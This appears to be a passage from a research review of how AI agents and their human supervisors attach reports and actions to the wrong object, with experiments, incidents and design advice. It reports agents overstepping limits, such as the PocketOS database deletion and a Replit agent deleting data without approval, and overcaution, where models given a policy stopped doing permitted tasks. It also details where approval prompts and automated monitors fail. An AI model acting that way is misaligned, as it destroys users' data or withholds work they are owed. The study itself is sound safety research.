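A written policy worked much less well. Zhao and colleagues tried a note saying that other customers might match the search, and a rule that the search did not prove who the customer was. This stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol from changing the wrong account, but only because they stopped making changes altogether. When no other customer had the same name, the note and rule reduced their completed tasks from 67 of 80 to 2. The shop's rules also let customers identify themselves by email, but the simulated customers had no email address to give.

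### Whether real tools hide matches

Search tools that return only the first match seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues had a model review the code of 418 search tools from agent software and benchmarks, and found four clear examples, two of them in versions of tau-bench.

Tools more often cut off a long list without saying so. Of the tools outside benchmarks that limited their results, 40% gave no sign that more might exist. In 73 of those 85 tools, the underlying service provided a sign, but the tool built for agents dropped it. Nearly all of these tools returned at least ten records, so two customers called Sophia Silva would normally both appear. A search for "launch plan" in a large company might be riskier. The researchers chose the software by hand, so these percentages don't show how often agents encounter such tools.

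Even a visible sign of another record helps only if the agent looks for it. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents to outside services and found no case in which an agent asked for a second batch of results. That finding did not hold in two other collections of logs, and it differs from the results of Zhao and colleagues' tests, in which the newest models opened the second record every time the search count included one.

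Petrova and colleagues' experiment suggests that which files a list includes matters more than their order. They gave five models lists of files and asked which file was most likely to contain the code at issue. A better ranking put the right file first in about 70% of lists, up from 50%, but no model's accuracy changed significantly. All of these lists contained the right file. In the full set of tasks, a simple keyword search missed the right file 44% of the time, and no ranking can recover a file that the search didn't return.

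### When a lucky guess counts as success

References to physical objects are even harder for agents to resolve. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *EgoUseBench*, tested agents that watch first-person video, such as smart glasses might record, and then shop or save places online. In 12 tasks, the user referred to an object that could be told apart from similar ones only by its position. Six models completed an average of 94% of these tasks when the request specified the target in words, but 56% when they had to identify it from video that arrived as they worked.

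The agents could have asked the user a question, and the answer to their first one would always have settled which object the user meant. But the test graded only the final state of the website, so an agent that guessed correctly received the same credit as one that asked. The 56% figure may therefore overstate how often the agents knew which object the user meant.

Unclear references can also make agents do more work without causing a visible error. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made some of the instructions vague or incomplete. In one version of a sales report task, the agent learned that several data sources were available but not which one was authoritative. When information of this kind was unclear or missing, agents processed an average of about 67,000 more tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) than with full instructions, and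 were no more successful. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents may have used some of these extra tokens to find and compare sources. AM-Bench doesn't count wrong targets separately, so it can't show how often this led an agent to the right source.

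## How people read, approve and misread agents' reports

The experiments on wrong records did not include a person who reads the agent's report or approves its next step. That person could catch the agent's mistake, miss it, or make a new one by applying a correct report to the wrong object. The agents in this section are AI systems, and most write software.

### Releasing the wrong copy

Suppose Dana runs an online shop and asks an agent to stop the checkout from charging some customers twice.

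| Step | What happens | Copy involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana opens the folder "shop" and asks for the fix | shop |
| 2 | The agent tries a fix in "shop", then makes a second copy, "shop-2", and tries a different fix there | Both |
| 3 | The agent runs the tests in "shop-2", and all 212 pass | shop-2 |
| 4 | The agent reports, "I fixed the double charge. All 212 tests pass." | shop-2, but the report doesn't name it |
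| 5 | Dana reads the report with "shop" open on her screen | shop, in Dana's mind |
| 6 | Dana releases "shop", which still has the first, faulty fix | shop |

In step 3 the log still connects the test results to the right folder. The agent drops the identifier in step 4, and Dana attaches the report to the wrong copy in step 5.

Some obvious checks would not catch the mistake. If Dana looked through the changes in "shop", she would find a plausible fix for the double charge, because the agent did write one there. If she saw the prompt "Release shop?", she would agree, because that is the folder she had in mind. Rerunning the tests in "shop" would expose the mistake if they cover the remaining fault, but Dana has little reason to rerun them, especially if she doesn't know that a second copy exists.

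### What the nearest experiments measure

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people a true report that could describe either of two objects, as Dana had, and counted how often they chose the wrong one. None appears to have measured how many people notice a wrong recipient, file or account in an approval prompt, either. The nearest experiments test whether people notice other faults in an agent's work.

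In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled a task. They sorted the complaints into 23 categories, such as ignoring an instruction or falsely claiming to have done something. No category covers acting on the wrong object, so any such cases would be scattered among the others. Users' own misreadings would be even harder to find this way, because the researchers were collecting failures by agents, and a user who misread a report might never learn what went wrong. In a follow-up survey, the failures that 73 experienced users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

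The experiment closest to Dana's case is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a fault they did not detect. Although the researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed the fault in just 28 of 71 cases (39%).

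These participants were wrong about what the tests covered, whereas Dana is wrong about which code the tests ran on. Each task had only one version of the code, so nobody could have released the wrong copy. But the study shows how much a true "all tests pass" can reassure people. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the fault in place.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but many of their extra checks could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault, and in five of those they misread it. Dana could likewise spend an hour carefully checking "shop"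 without asking whether the tests had run there.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done. One said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions. People at work seldom get such a warning, so 28% may be the better guide to ordinary use. Seeing the agent fail may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

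### Reading a long log

Dana could have found the second copy by reading the agent's log, but people often miss important details in logs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In these studies, an agent browsed the web and recorded each step in text and screenshots.

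In one task of the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one, and only three of those participants noticed.

The same task nearly produced a binding error. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed. The price for visitors may be correct but wrong for a local family. The researchers counted this as an error only if the participant had said where the family lived, so the study gives no error rate for it.

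In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Whether the process seems reasonable is a poor test for a binding error. Every step in the log of Dana's agent would look reasonable, because the agent did sensible work in "shop-2".

For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Participants judged whether finished answers were right, half of them with this display and half with the ordinary log. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, so accuracy was higher only because they rejected fewer correct ones. They caught the wrong answers faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271.

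When participants missed an error, however, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6), possibly because it put a green tick beside each requirement recorded as complete in the log, even if the log was wrong. A summary made from an agent's log will repeat any mistakes in it, and a tidy layout may make them more convincing.

### What approval prompts show

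Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. The user can then spot a wrong target, but only if the permission prompt identifies the target and the user reads the prompt.

Approval prompts often fail to identify the object an action will affect. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Usually, only file edits come with a preview of the resulting changes. Some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any details.

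A raw command may not say which copy of a project it will affect. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs whichever file of that name is in the current folder, so the prompt would look the same in "shop" and "shop-2". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this command to make a related point, that a short, routine prompt can hide what a script will do. It examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, they had approved a prompt that did not show what would happen to their files. (Some reports involved both.)

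Even when a prompt names the file, many users don't look at the name. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Only 32% said they check the named file. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true rate of careful reading is probably lower.

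The survey respondents were most careful about requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98% were more willing to allow an agent that would only read. This caution is sensible if the danger is damage to files, but it gives little protection against a true report about the wrong object, since an agent can make that mistake just by reading the wrong customer's account.

Anthropic, which argues for fewer permission prompts, reports the largest measurement of attention to them in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain all of that decline, since testers who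 got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click from the start.

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is not evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were harmful. The test with a planted command is much better evidence, but people may be more careful in ordinary work, since the testers were not using their own files and had little to lose. On the other hand, a command aimed at the wrong folder would probably be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous one, because everything except the folder would look normal.

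People did better with prompts in plain language, although the task was very different. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry supervising a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts stated the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

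That rate can't be compared directly with the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, because Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and unrequested actions were common. Some were also harmless enough that a user might welcome them. For example, 30 of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. None of the seven tested whether people would notice a message going to the wrong person, so the study can't show whether participants used the recipient's name to catch mistakes.

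### Running several agents at once

When one person supervises several agents, each report could belong to any of several tasks. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly work this way. Participants most commonly ran three sessions at once, and they lost track of which session was working on which feature. One said that after concentrating on one window, they couldn't remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another.

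Some developers give each agent its own branch (a separate version of the project) or worktree (a separate working folder). This stops the agents from overwriting one another's work, but it creates the near-identical copies that led to Dana's mistake. One developer kept to a single branch because several became confusing too quickly.

Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance. Each window's position then helps people identify its task, but the windows become so small that people can miss details. Supervising several sessions also makes it easier to send an instruction to the wrong agent. For example, a developer might type "yes, delete it" in the wrong window and give a valid approval to an agent that was asking about something else.

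Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows a card for each task, with the agent's status, the files it has touched and a button that opens its session. In a trial with 16 developers, the dashboard raised the rate at which they completed tasks by 63%, and they supervised one more agent on average at the busiest point. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The researchers did not count how often developers attached a report or an instruction to the wrong session, so the trial can't show whether the cards prevented such mistakes. If the error rate per task stayed the same, completing more tasks would produce more errors in total.

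### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The main account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a separate version of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with its credentials and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

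The volume held the data that customers were using. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because they were on the same volume. The newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model writes such explanations afterwards and can produce plausible but false ones. But the explanation fits what happened, since the agent had been working on staging and had no apparent reason to delete production data.

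If the explanation is right, the agent made a binding error about the scope of an identifier. It took the ID to refer to storage that only staging used, when deleting it would also destroy production data. The case differs from the wrong-record experiments, where the user had requested the action and the agent chose the wrong target. At PocketOS, the deletion would have gone beyond the task even if the volume had belonged only to staging.

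No report or prompt reached anyone before the deletion, so nobody misread one. Weak controls made the agent's error much more damaging. Techzine reports that the agent used an access token that was intended for a limited function but gave broad powers over the company's systems at Railway. Railway's interface also carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Crane blamed these systems more than the agent's decision. A token that worked only in staging could have prevented the loss even if the agent had made the same error.

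In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted live data during a test by Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur. According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive said that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and the company introduced automatic separation between development and production databases. This shows that the agent could reach the production database during development work, but not that it mistook one database for the other. The agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval, so it had no authority to make the deletion, whichever database it was trying to change.

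### When a person's approval helps

The best argument for human approval is that the user may be the only one who knows which object she meant. An agent that finds only one of two customers with the same name can't discover its mistake without new information, which the user can supply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else. If the agent had first shown the user the job's full name and owner, the user might have seen the mistake immediately.

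Human review can be worthwhile even when it catches only some errors, if those errors are serious. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, although its testers rejected few dangerous commands.

A reviewer who sees the same ambiguous name as the agent is likely to repeat its error. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests to email Alex and picks the wrong Alex in 10 of them. If every prompt reads "Send this email to Alex?", the user can't tell those 10 from the other 90. If she rejected one prompt in five at random, she would stop about two of the misaddressed emails and 18 of the correct ones. Of the 80 sent, about eight would still go to the wrong person, the same 10% as before. If the prompt included a surname or an email address, she could in principle reject only the 10 misaddressed emails.

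A unique identifier doesn't always solve this problem. If Railway had required Crane to confirm the deletion by volume ID alone, and he too had believed that the volume belonged only to staging, he might have agreed. A confirmation that listed what was on the volume would have given him information that the agent had not used.

Anthropic's study gives some indirect evidence that reviewers can share blind spots. An automated check reviewed the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the human testers. The published counts give four combinations:

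| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the automated check had made unrelated errors, the testers would have rejected about 14% of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 16. They rejected only six. Some commands may have been hard for both to recognize as dangerous, though chance could explain part of the gap with numbers this small. In this test, adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the commands were dangerous in themselves, so the result may not hold for ordinary commands with the wrong target, where the user's knowledge matters more.

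A reviewer can sometimes avoid the agent's error without knowing the right answer. The automated check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of the agent's searches, so it can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. It is still designed to block the deletion in the "cancel my job" example, because the user never named that particular job. It would also block the deletion if the agent had guessed the right job.

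The check can itself make a binding error by attaching the user's consent to the wrong action. In tests on 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped their instructions, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check might accept this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

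## Designing reports, interfaces and tests that keep the right object in view

Dana released the wrong copy of her shop after reading "I fixed the double charge. All 212 tests pass." The agent could have written this instead:

> The new fix for the double charge is in /home/dana/shop-2 (version 8c41f2e), a second copy of your project that I made to try a different approach. All 212 tests passed there at 14:32 on 3 March, using the test payment system. Your original folder, /home/dana/shop, still has my first fix, and I have not run the tests there.

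Each added detail guards against a different mistake.

| Detail | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|
| File path | Releasing the other copy |
| Version | Releasing a copy that somebody has edited since the tests |
| Environment | Assuming that the tests used live payments |
| Time | Relying on a result that is out of date |
| Why the agent used this copy | Accepting a choice that rests on a wrong assumption |
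| The other copy | Not knowing that there are two |

The last sentence of the new report probably matters most. The two paths differ by only two characters, so a hurried reader could take both for "shop". Dana doesn't know that a second copy exists, but learning that the fix in her own folder is still untested gives her a reason to stop.

The path alone doesn't identify the code that was tested, because the files in a folder can change after the tests. Git, the version-tracking system most programmers use, calculates each version's ID from the project's contents and history, so in practice an ID always refers to the same code.

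A model can also get these details wrong, so it would be safer for ordinary software to copy the path, version and time from the test log and for the model to write only the explanation. The stricter gate that Babu and Indukuri tested required a similar record of the evidence for each choice, such as an owner, a title or a date. This evidence also helps the agent ask a better question, such as whether the user means "Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success". Babu and Indukuri did not test whether the records helped a person reading them.

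### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish instructions that developers can give to their models, and some of these cover the details missing from Dana's report. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, from OpenAI, requires the coding agent Codex to give a stand-alone path every time it mentions a file. It also rules out "above" and "below", which make sense only to someone reading the whole message in order. Line numbers are optional, although an earlier change to the instructions, *Add file reference guidelines to gpt-5 prompt*, called for them. *System Prompt of Codex*, a copy of the agent's instructions published by a third party, also calls for references to terminal output, which could connect "all 212 tests pass" to a specific run.

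An agent could follow the file rules and still mislead Dana. Codex may give a full path, a path within the project or just a filename, but only the full path would show which copy of the shop a file is in, since both copies would contain "src/checkout.py".

The screen can also hide part of what the model wrote. *tui*, a note by pash-openai on a change to Codex's terminal display, explains that an earlier version showed only a link's label. It hid the full path, as well as the line number whenever the model had put it in the link rather than the label. The change restored the line numbers but not the full path. A developer who checks only the model's text would not know that readers never see part of it.

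Anthropic puts more emphasis on explaining identifiers. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model to write its final summary for someone who saw none of the work, to avoid labels it made up along the way, and to give each file or version "its own plain-language clause". *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* adds that when a task is ambiguous, the model should state which reading it assumed. It also covers long sessions, in which software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. If the summary says "the project folder" where the conversation said "/home/dana/shop-2", the agent may no longer be able to report the path correctly. The suggested instruction therefore asks for names, numbers and links to be "kept exactly".

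Neither company appears to have published a test of whether these instructions help readers identify the right object. The closest result is Anthropic's finding that telling the model to check each claim against a tool result nearly eliminated made-up progress reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Dana's original report would pass that check because a tool result did show 212 passing tests.

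Coding tests can't replace tests of the reports. Anthropic says in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations measure the code, so the scores would probably stay the same if shorter instructions led to vaguer reports.

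Some guidance could lead an agent to omit the most useful information in Dana's new report, that the fix is in "shop-2" and not in "shop". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes a prompt for reducing jargon and stock phrases, with instructions not to mention "what will remain unchanged" and not to write "X, not Y" when the user hasn't asked about Y. Dana never asked about a second copy, so an agent that took this literally might leave out where the fix isn't. Another prompt in the guide includes an instruction not to add warnings about hypothetical risks. The second copy is real, since the agent created it, but a model might still treat a warning about it as hypothetical.

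The same guide has better advice on approvals. It says the agent should do all the preparatory work first, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". A user who sees a finished draft with the recipient's address on it can check more than one who is only asked whether the agent may send an email. The guide also suggests that if an instruction file causes the agent to stop, the agent should name and link to that exact file.

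The companies' broader principles support clear identification but don't specify it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says that expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions can reduce the impact of errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while controlling real-world side effects. An agent that infers which Alex the user meant should arguably say so, but the principle leaves that to the model's judgment.

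### Pairing a code with a description

The improved report has 63 words and the original has nine. At 240 words a minute, the extra words take about 14 seconds to read, or 11 minutes a day for someone who receives 50 reports. Many people would start skipping them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 32% of practitioners said they check which file a permission request names, and a long path in every message could lower that share. A reasonable compromise is to put a short identifier in every report and mention other candidates only when they exist.

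Shortening an identifier can make it ambiguous. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends that, for privacy, agents handling customer records use the last four digits of an account number when they only need to refer to the account. If those digits are random, a company with 100,000 accounts has about ten accounts for every ending. Even with 100 accounts, there is a 39% chance that at least two share an ending, though any given account has only a 1% chance of sharing its ending with another. Adding a surname would nearly always identify the account without revealing the whole number.

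A code and a description work well together because they fail in different ways. "Build 412" is unique but easy to confuse with 413, while "the build with the new logo" is easy to recognise but may fit several builds. Someone who reads "build 412, with the new logo" and opens a build with the old logo knows something is wrong. This helps only if people stop when the code and the description disagree, which the gunship's crew in Kunduz did not do.

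A report should describe an object from the object's record, not from the user's request. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent deletes job 8841, "I cancelled your job (8841)" only repeats the user's words. "I cancelled job 8841, 'climate-sim', owned by P. Rao" would show a user who isn't P. Rao that the agent had deleted someone else's work. The Aurora police needed the same kind of description, taken from the theft record.

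The best-tested version of this idea is showing a patient's photograph beside their name, which was associated with fewer wrong-patient orders in two non-randomised hospital studies. A face is probably easier to recognise than a written description of a folder, so including such descriptions in agents' reports could have a much smaller effect.

### Five features of interfaces

Five interface features could help people keep track of the right object. In this table, "tested" means that researchers counted errors with and without the feature.

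| Feature | Mistake it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not reusing an identifier while people may still rely on it | Looking up an old number and getting a different object | Inferred from accidents |
| Showing when an identifier changes | Using a remembered number that is out of date | Inferred from accidents |
| Pointing at the object | Typing or remembering the wrong identifier | Inferred from accidents, with mixed results |
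| Check digits | Mistyping a number | Untested against wrong-object errors, though the arithmetic guarantees that they catch some typing mistakes |
| Typing the target's name | Acting on an object selected by mistake | Tested for hospital orders, untested for deletions by agents |

The first two are based mainly on Flight 655, where the effect of the reused track number is uncertain. The case still shows how soon a track number can be reused, since another aircraft had the airliner's old number about three minutes later.

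Designers can't always avoid reusing numbers. A system that labels 500 new objects a day would use up the four-digit numbers in 20 days. It could use longer numbers, which people find harder to remember, or wait before reusing each number. The wait has to last as long as somebody might still remember the old number or have it in a note, which could be minutes for an aircraft and years for a customer account. A third option is to give each object a permanent hidden number and let people use a short label. The Vincennes had such permanent numbers, but its operators couldn't see them.

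The display could show the old number beside the new one for a while, as in "4131 (was 4474)". This would be less intrusive than a notice at every change, which people might soon ignore. The program could also respond only when someone types a recently reassigned number. An operator who entered 4474 would see two lines, one for the airliner that used to have the number and one for the aircraft that has it now, each with its distance and bearing. Nobody would need to notice the change when it happened. No one appears to have tested this, and in combat even one extra line takes time to read.

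Pointing at an object avoids the need for numbers. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the Codex extension for code editors automatically gives the agent a list of the open files and any text the user has selected, so "fix this function" can refer to the highlighted one. But a selection left over from an earlier task could send the agent to the wrong function, much as the navigators in Djibouti left their cross hairs on the wrong position. Showing the user which text the agent will receive might prevent this. A report can also point the user to the right object by linking to the exact folder where the tests ran, which would have taken Dana to "shop-2".

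A person can select only from what the interface shows. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the payment company Stripe. Its service indicates when a list of customers continues, but its search tool for agents omits that indication. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no field for marking a tool's result as partial, and Zhao and colleagues suggest adding one. For irreversible changes, they also recommend that the search either list every competing record or check those records itself, as their street check did.

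### How check digits work

A check digit is an extra digit, calculated from the rest of a number, that lets a computer reject most mistyped versions. In one common method, the designer multiplies each digit by a weight and chooses the check digit so that the products add up to a multiple of 11.

Take the account number 5273, with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2:

5×5 + 2×4 + 7×3 + 3×2 = 25 + 8 + 21 + 6 = 60

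The next multiple of 11 is 66, so the check digit is 6 and the full number is 52736. If a number would need a check digit of 10, the company doesn't issue it. Mistyping one digit to give 52136 produces a total of 48, and swapping two digits to give 57236 produces 71. Neither total is a multiple of 11, so the computer rejects both numbers.

The method catches every mistake in a single digit. Changing a digit by d at a position with weight w changes the total by d × w. Since 11 is prime and both d and w are smaller than 11, d × w can't be a multiple of 11. The method also catches every swap of two different digits, because a swap changes the total by the difference between the digits times the difference between their weights. A random five-digit number still has about a one in 11 chance of passing.

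But 52841 is also a valid number, with a total of 66. If a clerk copies it from the wrong row of a list, the computer will accept it. The check digit shows only that a number is well formed, not that it belongs to the account the clerk meant. It would not have helped on the Vincennes either, since, according to the captain, the operator typed 4474 correctly.

Check digits also have a smaller benefit, which is to keep valid identifiers from being too similar. Because the method catches every single-digit mistake, any two valid numbers must differ in at least two places. Under a scheme like this, names such as 1Wendysgirl and 2Wendysgirl, which differ in one character, could not both exist. No trial appears to have measured whether a second differing digit is enough for a tired reader to notice.

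### Typing the name before a deletion

Some programs ask users to type the name of a project or database before deleting it. The best evidence for this check comes from hospitals, where re-entering a patient's details cut wrong-patient orders by about 40% in a randomised trial. The check suits deletions because they are rare and hard to undo, so a few seconds of typing is a small burden compared with the possible loss.

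Typing the object's name catches a mistake only if the user has a different name in mind from that of the object the program is about to affect. If Dana means to delete "shop-2" but has selected "shop", she will type "shop-2" and the program will refuse. Typing would not have stopped her actual mistake, because she was wrong about where the tests had run. To catch that, the prompt would have needed a line such as "The last tests in this folder ran on 1 March, before the latest changes."

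The program should also keep the name off the screen until the user has typed it. If the prompt reads "Type 'shop' to confirm", people can copy the word without thinking about which project they want to delete. Some clinicians in the Bronx seem to have copied patients' initials in this way.

When an agent is acting, a check that requires typing the target's name helps only if the name comes from the user, either in the original request or in answer to a question that doesn't supply it. An agent that has chosen the wrong database will fill in that database's name, because it takes the name from its own command. Someone who approves dozens of actions a day would soon resent typing a name for each one, so a designer might require it only for deletions, payments and messages to people outside the company.

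### A test of the reader

All of the developers' advice is plausible at best until somebody tests it on readers. Testers should give readers true reports about easily confused objects and check which object they attach each report to.

A suitable setting would be an imaginary company that is preparing several versions of its software for release. Each trial could run as follows:

1. The participant works with the versions for a few minutes, so that she has some of them in mind.
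2. A report arrives while one version is open on her screen. In half of the trials, it is the version the report describes.
3. She decides which version to release, or asks the agent a question first.
4. She then says which version she thinks the report described, with "I can't tell" as one of the options.
5. She separately rates how likely the report is to be true.

Researchers must score the last two answers separately. A participant who picks the wrong version and is 95% sure that the report is true has trusted a good report but misapplied it, while one who picks the right version but is only 40% sure has understood the report but doubts it. A single score for whether people "relied appropriately" would mix misapplying a report with doubting it. Researchers should also make a few of the reports false, so that rating their truth has a purpose, and analyse the false reports separately.

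Asking participants "which version did this describe?" will make them more careful in later trials, as feedback seems to have done in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The researchers could therefore ask half of the participants only for decisions and save the questions until the end. They should also report everyone's first-trial results separately, because that trial is closest to ordinary work, where nobody expects a trick.

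Each trial would vary four conditions that have caused trouble in real cases.

| Condition | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | "checkout" and "invoices" | "shop" and "shop-2" |
| Renumbering | The identifier stays the same | The identifier changes after the report arrives |
| Delay | The participant decides at once | She decides after 20 minutes of other work |
| Open items | Two | Eight |

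The experiment could compare a vague report with reports that give only a code, only a description, or both. If giving both justifies the extra length, it should help most when names are similar and delays are long.

Scores for two objects and eight objects aren't directly comparable, because guessing works better with two. Suppose a participant knows the right object in a share k of the trials and otherwise guesses at random among m objects. Her expected score is k + (1 − k)/m. A score of 80% corresponds to knowing the answer 60% of the time with two objects and 77% with eight. Real guesses are unlikely to be random, since people probably favour whatever is on the screen. The right object should therefore be on the screen in only half of the trials. If participants do much worse when it is off the screen, they are probably attaching reports to whatever they are looking at.

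The researchers should also count needless questions, meaning questions about which object the agent meant when the report had already identified it. Otherwise, a format that makes everyone ask every time would look perfect. They should measure reading time too. If the longer report takes an extra 14 seconds to read, 1,000 reports add nearly four hours. That is just under five minutes per wrong release prevented if the format prevents 50, but nearly four hours if it prevents only one.

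Such an experiment would need about 430 independent answers for each kind of report to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 5%. Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are more careful than others. If each person reads 20 reports and answers from one person have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 2.9 times as many answers, or roughly 1,250 from 63 people.

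Laboratory participants have little to lose, so their error rates may not match those at work. Companies that make agents could supplement the test with their own logs by adapting the hospitals' retract-and-reorder measure. The software would count each time a user released one version, withdrew it within 10 minutes and released another soon afterwards. Researchers would have to interview users to learn how many of these were real mix-ups, as Adelman and colleagues did with clinicians. Like the hospital measure, the count would miss mix-ups that users never noticed.

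### Testing which object an agent chooses

Tests of agents need similar changes. Zhao and colleagues recommend including duplicate records that a search can hide, user claims that the records contradict, and simulated users who can answer the question that would settle which record is the right one. These simulated users are important because an agent can ask a question and still learn nothing. In their shop test, two of the newest models made 14 changes after questioning whether they had the right account. None of these changes followed an answer that singled out one account, and ten followed an answer that could not have.

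They also want tests to record whether an agent opened the competing record, and to score wrong changes, privacy leaks and completed tasks together. Each score on its own can favour a bad design. For example, a search that never returns anything would prevent all wrong changes and leaks, while a count of completed tasks would not show what an agent had revealed while doing them.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Babu and Indukuri weight each kind of action by severity: low for reading, medium for drafting, high for sending or updating, and critical for deleting. These weights make sense for an action's direct effects, but they may understate the harm from reading. In Alex's refund example, the agent only read an account, but a manager who believes its report may refuse to pay a customer who is still owed money. Testers could count that harm by including what the report's reader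 does next.

### What zero errors can show

Suppose an agent makes no wrong-object errors in a test. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may not have come up. If each run has the same chance p of an error and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

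p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, this gives 0.99%. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

Babu and Indukuri had this result, with no wrong-entity actions in 300 runs for each of their two gated methods. But each set of 300 runs was five models attempting the same 60 tasks. If the models tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks, the four extra attempts at each task add little information. Their results probably overlapped at least sometimes, since without a gate all five models failed the same time-related tasks.

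The table shows how much the bound depends on this. A correlation of 0 means the models' results on a task are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same.

| Correlation between models on the same task | Equivalent number of independent runs | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.95% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.87% |

These bounds apply to errors per task attempted. Someone deciding whether to trust the gate may care more about errors per action it allows, and the ordinary gate allowed only 95 actions. If those actions were independent, finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate as high as 3.1%. With five models, the 95 actions could have come from as few as 19 tasks. In that case, if each task counts as only one independent observation, the bound rises to about 15%.

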